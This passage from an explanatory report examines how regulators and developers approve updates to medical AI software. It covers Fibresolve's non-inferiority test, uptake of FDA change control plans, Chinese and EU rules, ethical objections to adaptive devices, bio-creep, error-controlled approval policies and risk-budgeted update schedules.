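Both versions analysed scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The patients came from two US centres and had already been part of the study that supported version 1's authorisation. Testing both versions on the same patients, known as a paired test, makes the comparison more precise because an unusually difficult group of patients is difficult for both versions.

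Version 1 recognised 34 of the 83 patients with the disease and version 2 recognised 37, so sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6%. Version 2 also correctly cleared three more of the 217 patients without the disease, so specificity rose from 86.6% to 88.0%.

The plan did not require version 2 to be better. It required non-inferiority, which means evidence that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 10 percentage points. A difference measured in 300 patients may partly reflect chance, so the test uses a confidence interval, a range of true differences that are reasonably compatible with the data. The new version passes if

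lower end of the interval for (new − old) > −10 points

The 95% interval ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points for sensitivity and from −0.5 to +3.7 points for specificity. Version 2 passed easily on both measures, but because both intervals include zero, the test did not establish that it was an improvement.

The two versions disagreed about only ten patients. The published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. This is encouraging, but ten patients are too few to settle which version is better.

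A 10-point margin is wide for software that detects 41% of cases, since a true loss of that size would be about a quarter of version 1's detections. The company based the margin on the confidence interval for version 1's own result, which reached down to 31%. Version 2 also had to meet the original study's targets of sensitivity significantly above 30% and specificity significantly above 80%, and this requirement was stricter in practice. If version 2 had recognised 30 of the 83 patients, four fewer than version 1, it would still have passed the non-inferiority test, given an interval of the same width. But it would have missed the sensitivity target, because 30 out of 83 is not significantly more than 30%.

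Version 2 gave the same answer as version 1 for 97% of patients, so it remained largely predictable to doctors who had learned where version 1 tended to fail. But the update made the system only slightly more useful. Among patients whose lung function was still good, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases, so the new inputs did not help with mild disease, which is the hardest to see.

Version 2 also contains nothing learned from use. The company trained it on the same development patients as version 1, and the test patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018. The comparison therefore does not show whether either version's performance has drifted on current patients. It also does not explain the improvement, which could have come from the new network design or from any of the three new inputs. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues note that separating the effects of the inputs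 would have meant building versions outside the scope of the plan.

It is uncertain how much time the plan saved. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that an update of this kind could once have taken years to reach patients, but they did not measure the difference. Much of the saving probably comes from testing on existing patients instead of running a new clinical study. This weakens the evidence, because the company already knew how version 1 had performed on these patients, and no separate group confirmed the result.

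The fallback to version 1 lets doctors use the software when data are missing. It handled the 29 of 300 patients whose records lacked a breathing measurement. But if version 2 proved worse in practice, patients with complete records would still receive its results until the company withdrew it.

### Few plans and little retraining

Most manufacturers have not sought this flexibility. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined the 794 AI-enabled devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. FDA granted the first plan in the third quarter of 2023. Its guidance was only a draft until December 2024, which may explain some of the hesitation. Dabek and colleagues found that manufacturers with differing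 levels of experience could generally obtain a plan, and concluded that the barriers remain unidentified.

Retraining was rare before the plans existed. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) traced 416 AI devices through FDA's approval documents up to July 2023. Manufacturers had updated 101 of them at least once, but reported retraining the model on new data for only six. The most common update, made to 55 devices, added a new prediction task. For example, a program that found fractures in wrists might later find them in ankles and elbows too. More devices may have been retrained, because another 22 had model changes that the documents did not explain.

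González and colleagues see the cost of reapproval as a reason for the lack of retraining, but it is unlikely to be the only one. Ninety-five devices went through the approval process for other kinds of update, typically within a year and a half of the previous approval. Manufacturers seem to have thought that new features were worth a submission but that fresher training data usually wasn't. Wu and colleagues suggest that new features offer a stronger commercial incentive. Retraining also requires new cases, expert labels and computing, and a change control plan removes none of these costs. If manufacturers see little profit in retraining, making approval easier may not lead to many more updates.

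The existing plans vary in how much they tell users. Dabek and colleagues found a list of planned changes for 90% of the 43 plans, a testing protocol for 83%, arrangements for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. FDA may have seen more than the public record contains, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on a device has only that record. Of the plans with arrangements for notifying users, 70% involved changes to the labelling or instructions and 33% involved a notice in the software. A doctor who uses a program every day could easily miss a change in its instructions.

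### China and the European Union

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, explain that China's National Medical Products Administration requires the algorithm in a medical device to be locked, so the device cannot learn while in use. A manufacturer may still release new versions, but it must make a new submission for any major change. The regulator normally treats any change to the algorithm itself as major. Retraining the same algorithm on more data is major only if performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. The manufacturer can handle minor changes through its own quality system.

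Fibresolve version 2 would probably count as a major change in China because it adds a new network, even though its results did not differ significantly from version 1's. If the company had retrained version 1 on more patients and obtained the same results, the change would have been minor.

Under China's test for retraining, a manufacturer must go back to the regulator if performance changes by a statistically significant amount, even if it improves. A significant difference is harder to detect with few test cases, so a manufacturer that runs a small test may more easily classify a change as minor. In non-inferiority testing, by contrast, having few cases widens the confidence interval and makes the new version more likely to fail.

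In China, a manufacturer can strengthen its application by having an approved laboratory test the software on a certified dataset that the manufacturer cannot see. The regulator does not require this test, and Fibresolve's comparison had no such safeguard, but it would check an update more independently than a company's repeated use of the same patients.

The European Union's AI Act takes an approach closer to the American one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" will require a new conformity assessment, which checks whether a product meets the rules. The Act makes an exception for changes that the manufacturer defined during the first assessment and recorded in its technical documentation. It doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be, so a manufacturer can't be sure that a general promise to retrain the model each year would qualify.

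Medical devices in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which has no direct equivalent of a "substantial modification". A planned update might therefore qualify for the AI Act's exception and still need approval under device law from a notified body, one of the organisations that certify devices. That could mean a long wait, since González and colleagues cite a count from July 2023 in which only seven of 35 notified bodies were offering an audit within a year. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of the device rules that would let manufacturers agree change control plans with their notified bodies, which could remove much of this conflict.

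### Ethical objections to devices that keep changing

Doctors may find it hard to use a changing device well, even if regulators allow the changes, because experience with an earlier version can mislead them, as in Bansal and colleagues' example. Hatherley and Sparrow add that a doctor may be unable to find out what has changed, since the reasoning of many machine-learning systems is obscure even to experts.

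Hatherley and Sparrow offer a partial reply. Doctors already adjust to new tests and treatments, and those who work at several hospitals get used to differences in equipment. But an adaptive device is attractive because it can improve faster than ordinary tools and without human help, so it may also change faster than doctors can follow. This supports infrequent, well-explained updates more than a permanent lock. A device that changes once a year, with a clear account of the differences, is probably no harder for a doctor to adjust to than other new equipment.

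If a device's performance changes as it learns, patients may also find it harder to give informed consent. Doctors do not usually have to tell patients what software they consulted before making a recommendation, so Hatherley and Sparrow see little difficulty with most diagnostic programs. They are more concerned about software that helps deliver treatment, such as the software in a surgical robot. A patient's second operation may carry different risks from the first, and general information about the device would not describe them.

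A change control plan can largely answer this objection if a person has to release each update. Every version then has test results and updated instructions before it is used on patients. This does not work for a device that learns continuously, because the version in use on a given day may have no test results of its own. Limits on how far the device can change would at least let the manufacturer describe the range of risks.

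If each hospital's copy learns separately, some copies may improve while others stagnate until they are effectively obsolete. The quality of a patient's care would then depend on which copy the hospital has, which raises questions of fairness. Hatherley and Sparrow add that having more copies makes it more likely that one will fail badly enough to undermine support for all of them.

A locked device avoids this divergence, but it can still work much better in one hospital than another. Wu and colleagues showed this with models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. A model trained at a hospital in Maryland had an AUROC of about 0.84 on that hospital's patients but only 0.65 on patients in Boston. Retraining it on 5,000 Boston X-rays raised the Boston figure to 0.88 and lowered the Maryland figure to 0.69. Across six such pairings of three hospitals, retraining raised the AUROC by an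 average of 0.075 at the new hospital and lowered it by an average of 0.176 at the original one.

A manufacturer that updates a shared model to suit one hospital may therefore harm patients at another. Part of the loss occurred because the researchers retrained the models only on the new hospital's images. González and colleagues report that mixing in stored examples from earlier data has helped models learn new material without losing the old. Separate local versions could be fairer, and FDA's guidance permits them if the plan describes the conditions that justify them. Babic and colleagues' principle of treating similar patients similarly does not settle whether to use one shared model or local versions, because it could mean applying the same rule to everyone or giving everyone equally accurate results.

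Learning in use can also make treatment resemble research. In a clinical trial, participants accept an uncertain treatment partly so that future patients will benefit, which is why an ethics committee reviews the trial and participants give specific consent. A patient whose device learns continuously similarly receives a version that nobody has fully tested, and the resulting data may improve the device for other people. If this counts as research, hospitals would need forms of review and consent that ordinary care does not require.

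One reply is that medicine has always learned from routine care. Surgeons improve with practice, and hospitals study their own records to improve how they work. The comparison is most convincing when a device learns from a patient to help that same patient, as the Boston alarm was meant to do, and less so when data from one group of patients automatically change the treatment of others, because no doctor has judged whether the lesson applies to them.

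Another reply is to separate learning from treatment. A manufacturer can collect records, retrain the model and test it on stored cases while patients still receive an authorised version. Patients then contribute data without being the first to try each change. The separation is incomplete because a test on stored scans, such as Fibresolve's, cannot show how doctors will respond to a new version or whether patients will do better. The first patients treated after the update provide that evidence, as they do when a hospital starts using a new locked device.

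## Deciding when a retrained model may replace the current one

Fibresolve's plan would have accepted a new version that was slightly worse than the old one. That is a reasonable allowance for chance in a single update. But if a manufacturer releases a new version every month and judges each one against the last, small losses can add up to a large one.

A manufacturer could avoid this by releasing only versions that it has proved to be better. But proving a small improvement takes a lot of data, so many useful updates would never reach patients. Statisticians have proposed two less drastic solutions. One tests every new version and limits how often a bad one may pass. The other sets the dates of updates in advance, far enough apart that a harmful update is unlikely.

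### How small losses add up

Drug researchers use the term bio-creep for a gradual decline through a series of non-inferiority trials. If each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved, the latest drug may eventually be much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, showed that this can also happen with medical software. They considered the risk greater than with drugs because software is quick and easy to change and a manufacturer can study the results so far before proposing its next version.

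FDA's 2019 proposal gave no specific design for an approval policy. To supply one, Feng and colleagues began by defining an acceptable update. If *m*ₖ is the result on performance measure *k*, a new version is acceptable compared with an old one when

*m*ₖ(new) ≥ *m*ₖ(old) − *ε*ₖ for every measure, and *m*ₖ(new) > *m*ₖ(old) for at least one

where *ε*ₖ is the non-inferiority margin. A policy approves the new version only if the data rule out, at a chosen error level, that the update is unacceptable. This is stricter than Fibresolve's non-inferiority test, which did not require an improvement on any measure.

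Comparing each new version only with the one before it permits bio-creep, in which version B is acceptable compared with A, and C compared with B, but C is unacceptable compared with A. Suppose a program starts with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and an update may lower either by up to 5 points. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the two measures switch roles at the next update. Every update is within the margin, but after ten of them both measures have fallen to 73.75%, more than 5 points below where they started.

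| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| 1 | 77.50% | 81.25% |
| 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| 10 | 73.75% | 73.75% |
| 20 | 67.50% | 67.50% |
| 40 | 55.00% | 55.00% |

Every update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after two updates the program is worse than the original on both measures. After 40, it is little better than a coin toss, which would score 50% on each measure.

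A manufacturer could produce such a series without meaning to, for example by dropping inputs to make the program cheaper or simpler, or by repeatedly fitting its models too closely to the training data. Feng and colleagues also mention less innocent motives, since companies have sometimes changed products to extend a patent or to make it harder for competitors to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

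### Four approval policies

The study compared two simple policies with two that control errors:

- The original-version policy tests each proposal against the first approved version.
- The current-version policy tests each proposal against the version in use.
- The count policy limits the expected number of bad approvals in any period of a set length.
- The ratio policy limits bad approvals in relation to the number of proven improvements.

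The simple policies test every proposal at the 5% level, so an unacceptable version has at most about a 5% chance of passing any one test. Comparing proposals with the original version keeps performance from falling far below the original's but doesn't protect later gains. If the original was weak, even a poor proposal may pass. Comparing proposals with the current version protects recent gains but allows the decline shown in the table above.

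The FDA's final guidance asks manufacturers to compare each retrained model with both the previous version and the original. A program that had improved from 70% to 85% could still lose most of that gain in small steps, because each version would be close to the last and none would be far below the original.

The two stricter policies close this gap by comparing each proposal with every version approved so far. They count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier one. Testing starts with the oldest version and stops at the first failure, which removes the need for a further statistical correction for the number of comparisons. A proposal that doesn't pass at once can wait a few periods while more patient data arrive.

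In the simulations, the count policy allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 periods. Each new test uses up part of this allowance until it drops out of the window. If a proposal arrives every period, the average test has to use a significance level of about 1% instead of 5%.

The ratio policy increases the allowance when the product improves. An approved version becomes the new benchmark when it proves superior to the previous one, and the policy divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks. With two new benchmarks in the window, the allowance rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Feng and colleagues chose not to divide by the number of approvals because a manufacturer could increase that number by switching back and forth between two acceptable versions.

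### How many good updates get through

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a margin of 5 points for sensitivity and specificity. The table shows the average number of updates approved after the first version, then the average sensitivity over the whole run. Specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Proposals steadily get worse | Proposals rise and fall | Model retrained on growing data | Each proposal much better |
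|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0; 78.8% | 0; 69.7% | 0; 57.4% | 0; 68.2% |
| Approve everything | not reported | 98; 76.2% | 38; 92.2% | 18; 79.0% |
| Original-version | 1.2; 78.1% | 42.4; 76.6% | 21.1; 84.5% | 16.2; 77.9% |
| Current-version | 8.9; 76.1% | 2.7; 79.1% | 3.5; 84.0% | 3.4; 77.1% |
| Count | 1.0; 78.4% | 1.9; 78.7% | 2.2; 82.5% | 3.0; 75.3% |
| Ratio | 0.9; 78.4% | 1.9; 78.7% | 2.5; 82.5% | 3.0; 75.7% |

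When the proposals steadily got worse, as in the worked example, the current-version policy approved about nine of them over 200 periods. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%, and specificity fell by almost as much. The two stricter policies each approved about one update and lost about one point of sensitivity.

The original-version policy failed when the proposals first improved and then alternately got worse and better. It approved 42 updates, and in its worst 15-period window an average of 6.3 approvals were bad. Because the original version was so weak, proposals could pass even when they were worse than the version in use. The current-version policy did slightly better than the stricter policies in this situation, so a manufacturer that tested only this situation might see no reason to adopt a stricter one.

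The stricter policies let very few updates through even when most were good. When a model was retrained on growing data, the approve-everything policy released 38 updates and the count policy released about two. Those few updates were enough to bring sensitivity to 95% by the end of the run, compared with 96% under the approve-everything policy. But patients waited longer for the improvement, so average sensitivity was nearly 10 points lower. Most of that loss came from requiring any test before release. The current-version policy averaged eight points less than approving everything, and the count policy lost only another point and a half.

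The extra loss was slightly greater when every proposal improved both measures by four points. The count policy averaged 75.3%, compared with 77.1% for the current-version policy and 79.0% for approving everything. The difference comes from the delay before each of the roughly three updates needed to take the program from 68% to 80%.

The conclusion that error control prevents bio-creep "without substantial sacrifices" is therefore fair when error control is compared with a simpler test, but less convincing when a developer's models are reliably improving. A regulator usually cannot know in advance whether they will, which is a good reason to accept some delay.

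### The cost of a permanent limit on errors

The stricter policies limit bad approvals only over the last 15 periods, so bad approvals can still accumulate slowly over many years. A manufacturer could instead limit them over the product's whole life, but each test would then permanently use up part of the allowance, until hardly any proposal could pass.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calculates this effect for a system that modifies itself, with a 5% limit on the chance of ever accepting an update that is no improvement. When the paper's test could use the whole 5%, it had a 29% chance of detecting a certain small improvement. By the tenth test, its share had fallen to about 0.05%, and the chance of detecting the same improvement was less than 5%. Even the best possible test at that level, using the same amount of data, would have had at most a 15% chance.

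The lifetime limit prevented little harm in the simulations. Separate tests at the 5% level let through more errors, but nearly all of these were updates that made no difference to performance. In one setting, the lifetime limit also reduced the average number of beneficial updates per run from 5.4 to 5.0 and used more test data.

Feng and colleagues doubt that a fully automatic policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts carry out a thorough review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

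Limiting the proportion of bad updates, much as the ratio policy does, may be more practical than limiting the chance of ever making one. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compares the two approaches on language-model agents that propose changes to their own instructions, memory and procedures while the underlying model stays frozen. The experiments used two models and three sets of tasks, with 30 rounds of proposals in each run. When a simple rule accepted any version that scored higher on a sample of tasks, on average 46% of the accepted updates were no better than the version they replaced. Limiting the expected proportion of seriously worse updates reduced this figure to 3%.

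The stricter rule accepted only about 14% of the proposals that were real improvements, compared with 51% for the simple rule. Yet agents under the stricter rule improved by an average of 24.8 points, slightly more than the 23.6 under the simple rule, because they kept their gains. The simple rule still did better in two of the six combinations of model and task. Two rules that limited the chance of making any error over the whole run were of little use, since one never accepted an update and the other accepted three across all runs.

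A permanent limit on the risk of releasing a bad version is more practical when fresh test data are easy to produce. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) considers software that analyses data and decides whether a result meets a standard. Developers can simulate new datasets whose results should fail the standard, and test each new version on them. This method can keep the chance of ever releasing a version with too high an error rate below a chosen limit, regardless of how the updates are produced. The guarantee covers errors under the simulated conditions, so it would be much harder to apply to a program that reads scans from real patients.

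### Planning updates within a budget

A new version can't be tested until it exists, but a manufacturer may have to say when it will update a product before training any of the later versions, as in a change control plan. In *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) ask which update dates would benefit patients most while keeping harmful updates rare.

In their main example, the system learns a policy that chooses between two treatments for each patient. Training produces a new version in every one of *T* periods. The value of a version, *V*, is the average outcome if the whole population receives the treatments it recommends. If *m*(*t*) is the version in use in period *t*, the problem is to

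maximise E[(1/*T*) Σₜ *V*(*m*(*t*))]

subject to E[number of periods in which *V*(*m*(*t*)) < *V*(*m*(*t* − 1))] ≤ *B*

where E means the expected value. The budget *B* is the largest acceptable expected number of harmful updates over all *T* periods. A budget of 0.1 would allow, on average, one harmful update in every ten products that followed such a schedule.

Zhou and colleagues assume that later versions are at least as good on average, although any particular version may be worse than an earlier one. It then never helps to release an old version when a newer one is available, so a schedule is just a list of update dates. They represent it as a path through points numbered 1 to *T* + 1. A step from *i* to *j* means using version *i* from period *i* until version *j* replaces it. Each step has a reward and a risk:

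*R*(*i*, *j*) = ((*j* − *i*)/*T*) · E[*V*(*i*)]

*S*(*i*, *j*) = P(*V*(*j*) < *V*(*i*))

The last step, to *T* + 1, only marks the end of the schedule and carries no risk. The rewards along a path add up to the average value in use, and the risks add up to the expected number of harmful updates, even if one harmful update makes another more likely.

Take an invented example with four periods, in which the versions have expected values of 0.50, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70. Replacing version 1 carries a risk of 0.20 in period 2, 0.10 in period 3 and 0.06 in period 4. Replacing version 2 carries a risk of 0.25 in period 3 and 0.12 in period 4, and replacing version 3 in period 4 carries a risk of 0.30. These are five of the eight possible schedules:

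| Versions used | Average value | Expected harmful updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.575 | 0.20 |
| 1, 3 | 0.580 | 0.10 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0.600 | 0.32 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.615 | 0.75 |

The best schedule makes a single update in period 3 when the budget is 0.25, but updates in periods 2 and 4 and skips period 3 when the budget is 0.35. A larger budget can therefore change the whole schedule, as Zhou and colleagues also saw in their experiments.

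Listing every schedule soon becomes impossible, since each additional period doubles the number. A dynamic programme avoids this by solving smaller problems first. Let *F*(*j*, *b*) be the highest total reward on any path from point 1 to point *j* whose total risk is at most *b*. The path must have reached *j* from some earlier point *i*, so

*F*(*j*, *b*) = max over *i* < *j* with *S*(*i*, *j*) ≤ *b* of {*F*(*i*, *b* − *S*(*i*, *j*)) + *R*(*i*, *j*)}

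The calculation starts with *F*(1, *b*) = 0 and works forwards to *F*(*T* + 1, *B*). It records the best previous point at each stage so that the schedule can be traced back from the end. The program divides the budget into small units and rounds every risk up, so rounding never understates a schedule's estimated risk.

Developers estimate the rewards and risks from past data. They repeat the training process on many historical sequences, record the value of the version at each stage, and count how often version *j* did worse than version *i*. The Perth children's hospital could similarly replay its records, as Williams and colleagues did, and count how often each new version had a larger bed error than the old one.

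The resulting schedule doesn't depend on how the new version performs, so if version 30 turns out badly, it still goes out on the planned date. In practice a developer would probably combine the two approaches, using a schedule to decide when to propose an update and a test to decide whether to release it. Keeping a version that failed its test would change the risk of every later update, so the developer would need to recalculate the schedule.

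### How long to wait

A simplified model shows how the waiting time depends on the budget. Suppose each period of learning adds *μ*/*T* to the value on average, with random variation that has a standard deviation of *σ*/*T*. After *h* periods, the average gain has grown in proportion to *h*, but the standard deviation only in proportion to √*h*. The chance that the new version is worse than the old one is then

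Φ(−*μ*√*h*/*σ*)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A schedule that updates every *h* periods makes about *T*/*h* updates, so it stays within budget if

Φ(−*μ*√*h*/*σ*)/*h* ≤ *B*/*T*

Take *μ*/*σ* = 0.5 and *T* = 1,000. If the developer updated in every period, each update would have a 31% chance of being harmful, and about 308 of the 999 updates would be. The condition above gives these waiting times for three much smaller budgets:

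| Budget of harmful updates | Wait between updates | Chance that an update is harmful | Share of the possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 30 periods | 1 in 330 | 3.0% |
| 0.01 | about 44 periods | 1 in 2,300 | 4.4% |
| 0.001 | about 59 periods | 1 in 17,000 | 5.9% |

The last column compares the schedule with updating in every period. On average, patients use a version that is about *h*/2 periods old, so the schedule loses roughly *h*/*T* of the gain that learning could have provided.

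Each tenfold reduction in the budget adds 14 or 15 periods to the wait. The delay grows slowly because the chance of a harmful update falls almost exponentially as *h* increases. If a period is one day, updating every two months instead of every month reduces the expected number of harmful updates by a factor of 100.

The wait depends much more on how reliably the model improves, measured by *μ*/*σ*. With a ratio of 0.25 instead of 0.5, a budget of 0.01 requires a wait of about 140 periods instead of 44. A developer that misjudges this ratio could choose a schedule that is far too risky or needlessly slow.

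Zhou and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for very long schedules, in which the wait grows in proportion to log(*T*/*B*) · 2*σ*²/*μ*². The formula correctly predicts that extra safety comes to require relatively little extra waiting, but it gives 92 periods in the middle row of the table, where solving the condition directly gives 44. Their simulations closely matched the formula's pattern, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. Waiting times can follow the right pattern and still be inaccurate, so a developer should use the dynamic programme to set dates.

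### What the planned schedules achieved

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on three artificial learning problems with different amounts of noise. For each problem, they simulated 400 sequences of 300 patients, with a new model version after every five patients. In the least noisy problem, with a budget of 0.01, the planned schedule captured 82% of the gain from updating every time, compared with 53% for the best schedule with fixed intervals. Most updates in the planned schedule came in the first half of the sequence because learning was fastest at the beginning.

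Much of this advantage came from varying the intervals. A simpler method that varied the intervals but allowed every update the same share of the risk was never more than 0.06 behind, on a scale where 0 means never updating and 1 means updating every time.

In the noisiest problem, the method could not make any updates with a budget below 0.203, so it kept the first version throughout. The result was more extreme with data from the International Stroke Trial, which had randomly assigned patients to receive aspirin or not. The researchers trained treatment rules on 4,000 patients, then added 250 at a time until they reached 15,250. The smallest budget that allowed any useful update was 0.432, meaning that even the safest one had an estimated 43% chance of making the treatment rule worse. Updating at every opportunity would have produced about 22 harmful updates out of 45, roughly the number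 expected by chance.

A developer with such data gains very little by releasing new versions, so freezing the model is a sensible result of the calculation. Developers can thus use the method to find cases where freezing a model sacrifices almost no usefulness. The Oxford antibiotic models might be another example, since retraining them hardly changed their performance.

Very small budgets need more caution. With 400 historical sequences, an update that was never harmful in the data could still have a true risk of nearly 1%. Two such updates could together exceed a budget of 0.01, even though the program would count their risk as zero. The program is also likely to choose updates whose estimated risk is too low by chance, and the experiments used the same estimates to choose the schedules and to score them. Zhou and colleagues provide a version that adds an allowance for this uncertainty,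 but they did not use it for the main results.

### When the population changes

Both designs mainly assume that the patients and the meaning of their data stay the same, but drift is one of the main reasons to update a medical model.

Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that were worse than the current version on average but looked better at certain times, as might happen with a seasonal illness. The count policy, which was designed to prevent harm, approved an average of 0.8 updates and ended with a sensitivity of 63%. Locking the first version in place would have given 77%. The policy had approved versions that suited the recent data just before conditions changed again. Changing conditions did not cause this problem as long as the same version remained better throughout.

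A planned schedule cannot respond to an event such as the arrival of COVID-19 in Western Australia, because its risk estimates for each update come from past learning under stable conditions. The budget also counts only harm from updating, so it leaves out the harm done when the old model gets steadily worse before the next scheduled update, as the frozen Perth model did.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) relaxes the assumption that the population stays the same by allowing limited changes. Its method uses recent results to adjust how cautious the approval policy is, and it can withhold a prediction when no version seems reliable. When conditions change sharply, it approves updates more slowly and withholds more predictions. This protects patients from bad advice but leaves doctors without help whenever a prediction is withheld.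 The method needs correctly labelled cases from the current population in every period, which many hospitals could not supply.

An update can also change the data that developers later use to judge it. Vaid and colleagues showed how this might happen in intensive care by simulating successful warnings. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) tries to correct for such effects when agents edit their own instructions, but offers no proof that the combined method is safe. Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the version in use has no effect on future training data. That assumption may be realistic for a scan-reading program tested against independent diagnoses, but it is hardly realistic for an alarm that prompts treatment.

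### When the score is late or incomplete

Every method in this section needs a score for comparing one version with another. For some products, that score takes years to obtain. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for early cancer, which the company GRAIL was evaluating against diagnoses made within the following 30 months. A monthly approval test could not use such a measure. A positive result might also lead doctors to look harder for cancer, so the blood test could influence the diagnoses used to judge it.

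Developers can save time by reusing the same test cases, as IMVARIA did with Fibresolve, but later versions may come to fit those cases without improving on other patients. Feng and colleagues' guarantees hold only if each test uses new monitoring data, and gathering a new dataset for every minor update is often impractical. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a joint project with the University of California, San Francisco, to develop a method for approving updates with a single test set.

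In their experiments, Gao and colleagues drew repeatedly on the same 200 examples and, to compensate, required stronger evidence before accepting an update. Without that correction, 23% of the updates accepted in one setting were no better than the version they replaced. With a strong enough correction, the figure fell to zero. They could not say how to determine the right correction from the data, so a developer would have to use judgement.

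A single average can also hide harm to a particular group. The update that Siddappa and colleagues studied would probably have counted as safe under a schedule based on average value, despite its effect on patients without laboratory results. Feng and colleagues' test could treat each group's results as a separate measure with its own margin. The update would then fail, but each additional group needs enough patients for a reliable comparison.

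*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) proposes a check of this kind that keeps the old version if the new one fails in any group. In small tests with images of handwritten digits, the check certified no upgrades. Its guarantee covers only one attempt, and each later release would use up more of the permitted error and loss.

### When harmful updates differ in severity

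Zhou and colleagues' budget counts harmful updates regardless of how harmful they are. An update that reduces a program's sensitivity by a tenth of a point uses as much of the budget as one that reduces it by 30 points. Feng and colleagues' margin separates small losses from larger ones, but their policies count every bad approval beyond the margin equally. The guarantee in *Statistical Gödel Machines* likewise places no limit on the size of a rare loss.

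In the waiting-time example, most harmful updates would do little harm. With a budget of 0.1, the average harmful update would lose only as much value as the model normally gains in about three periods, and the next update, 30 periods later, would probably more than make up for it. Updating in every period would cause 308 harmful updates but still give patients the highest average value, because the setbacks would be small and brief.

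Average performance therefore cannot justify the budget, because the budget never improves it. The budget makes sense if a harmful update has consequences that the average does not capture. For instance, doctors may lose trust in a program that sometimes gets worse, or a hospital may have to investigate every decline. If these consequences are minor, a budget of 0.001 makes patients wait longer for very little benefit.

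The greatest danger in practice probably comes from failures that the simplified model leaves out, such as a mistake in the training data or an input whose meaning has changed. Waiting longer gives little protection against these failures, which can still cause a large loss. Testing the finished version, or having a quick way to return to the old one, would help much more. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work give more weight to severe losses, but a developer would then need to estimate the size of rare failures from a history that may not contain any.

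## How fast and how often a learner needs to change

Approval tests and planned schedules, including Zhou and colleagues' budget for harmful updates, control which versions of a model go into use. Designers can also restrict the learning itself by limiting how much each observation changes the system, how often the system may change its behaviour, or how much it may lose while it experiments. Under simple assumptions, theorists can calculate how much less useful each limit makes the system.

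### How far to move at each step

Suppose a bedside program keeps a running estimate *m* of a child's normal heart rate. The true level wanders, changing at each step by a random amount *w* with variance *q*. Each reading *y* equals the true level plus noise *v* with variance *r*. The program moves its estimate a fraction *a* of the way towards each reading:

*m* ← *m* + *a*(*y* − *m*)

This is the basic training step for a neural network, applied to the error ½(*y* − *m*)², so *a* is the learning rate.

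Let *e* be the true level minus the estimate. By the time the next reading arrives, the level has moved and the gap is *e* + *w*. The program closes a fraction *a* of that gap, but it also takes in the same fraction of the noise:

*e*(new) = (1 − *a*)(*e* + *w*) − *av*

The three random quantities are independent, so their variances add. In the long run the variance of the error settles at a value *P* that a further step leaves unchanged:

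*P* = (1 − *a*)²(*P* + *q*) + *a*²*r*

Solving for *P* gives the steady error:

*P* = ((1 − *a*)²*q* + *a*²*r*) / (*a*(2 − *a*))

The *q* part comes from lagging behind the true level, and the *r* part comes from following the noise. The table uses *r* = 1 and *q* = 0.01, so the true level typically moves by 0.1 per step. The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Learning rate *a* | Error from lag | Error from noise | Total error *P* | Typical change in the estimate per step |
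|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

The best rate here is about 0.095. When drift is small compared with noise, the best rate is roughly √(*q*/*r*).

A frozen estimate has no steady error, because its error grows by *q* at every step. If the error starts at 0.10, it reaches 0.50 after 40 steps and 1.00 after 90, when the latest reading alone would be just as accurate. A very slow learner avoids this unlimited growth. At *a* = 0.01, the estimate changes so little at each step that it is easy to anticipate, but its error is still bounded.

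Slow learning causes more error after a sudden change. With a learning rate of *a* = 0.01, the learner takes 69 steps to correct half of a jump in the true level, compared with seven steps at *a* = 0.1.

Designers rarely know the drift variance *q* in advance. If it were 1 instead of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.1 would be too low, giving an error of 4.3 compared with 0.62 at the best rate. If it were 0.0001, the same rate would be too high, giving an error of 0.05 instead of the best possible 0.01. Both mistakes multiply the error several times, but learning too slowly adds far more error. Engineers face a similar choice when they set how fast an aircraft's controller adapts, although a high rate in that setting can bring dangers that this formula leaves out.

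### How many times to change

The heart-rate program gets a reading whatever it does, but a system that chooses between actions learns only about the ones it tries. The standard model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".

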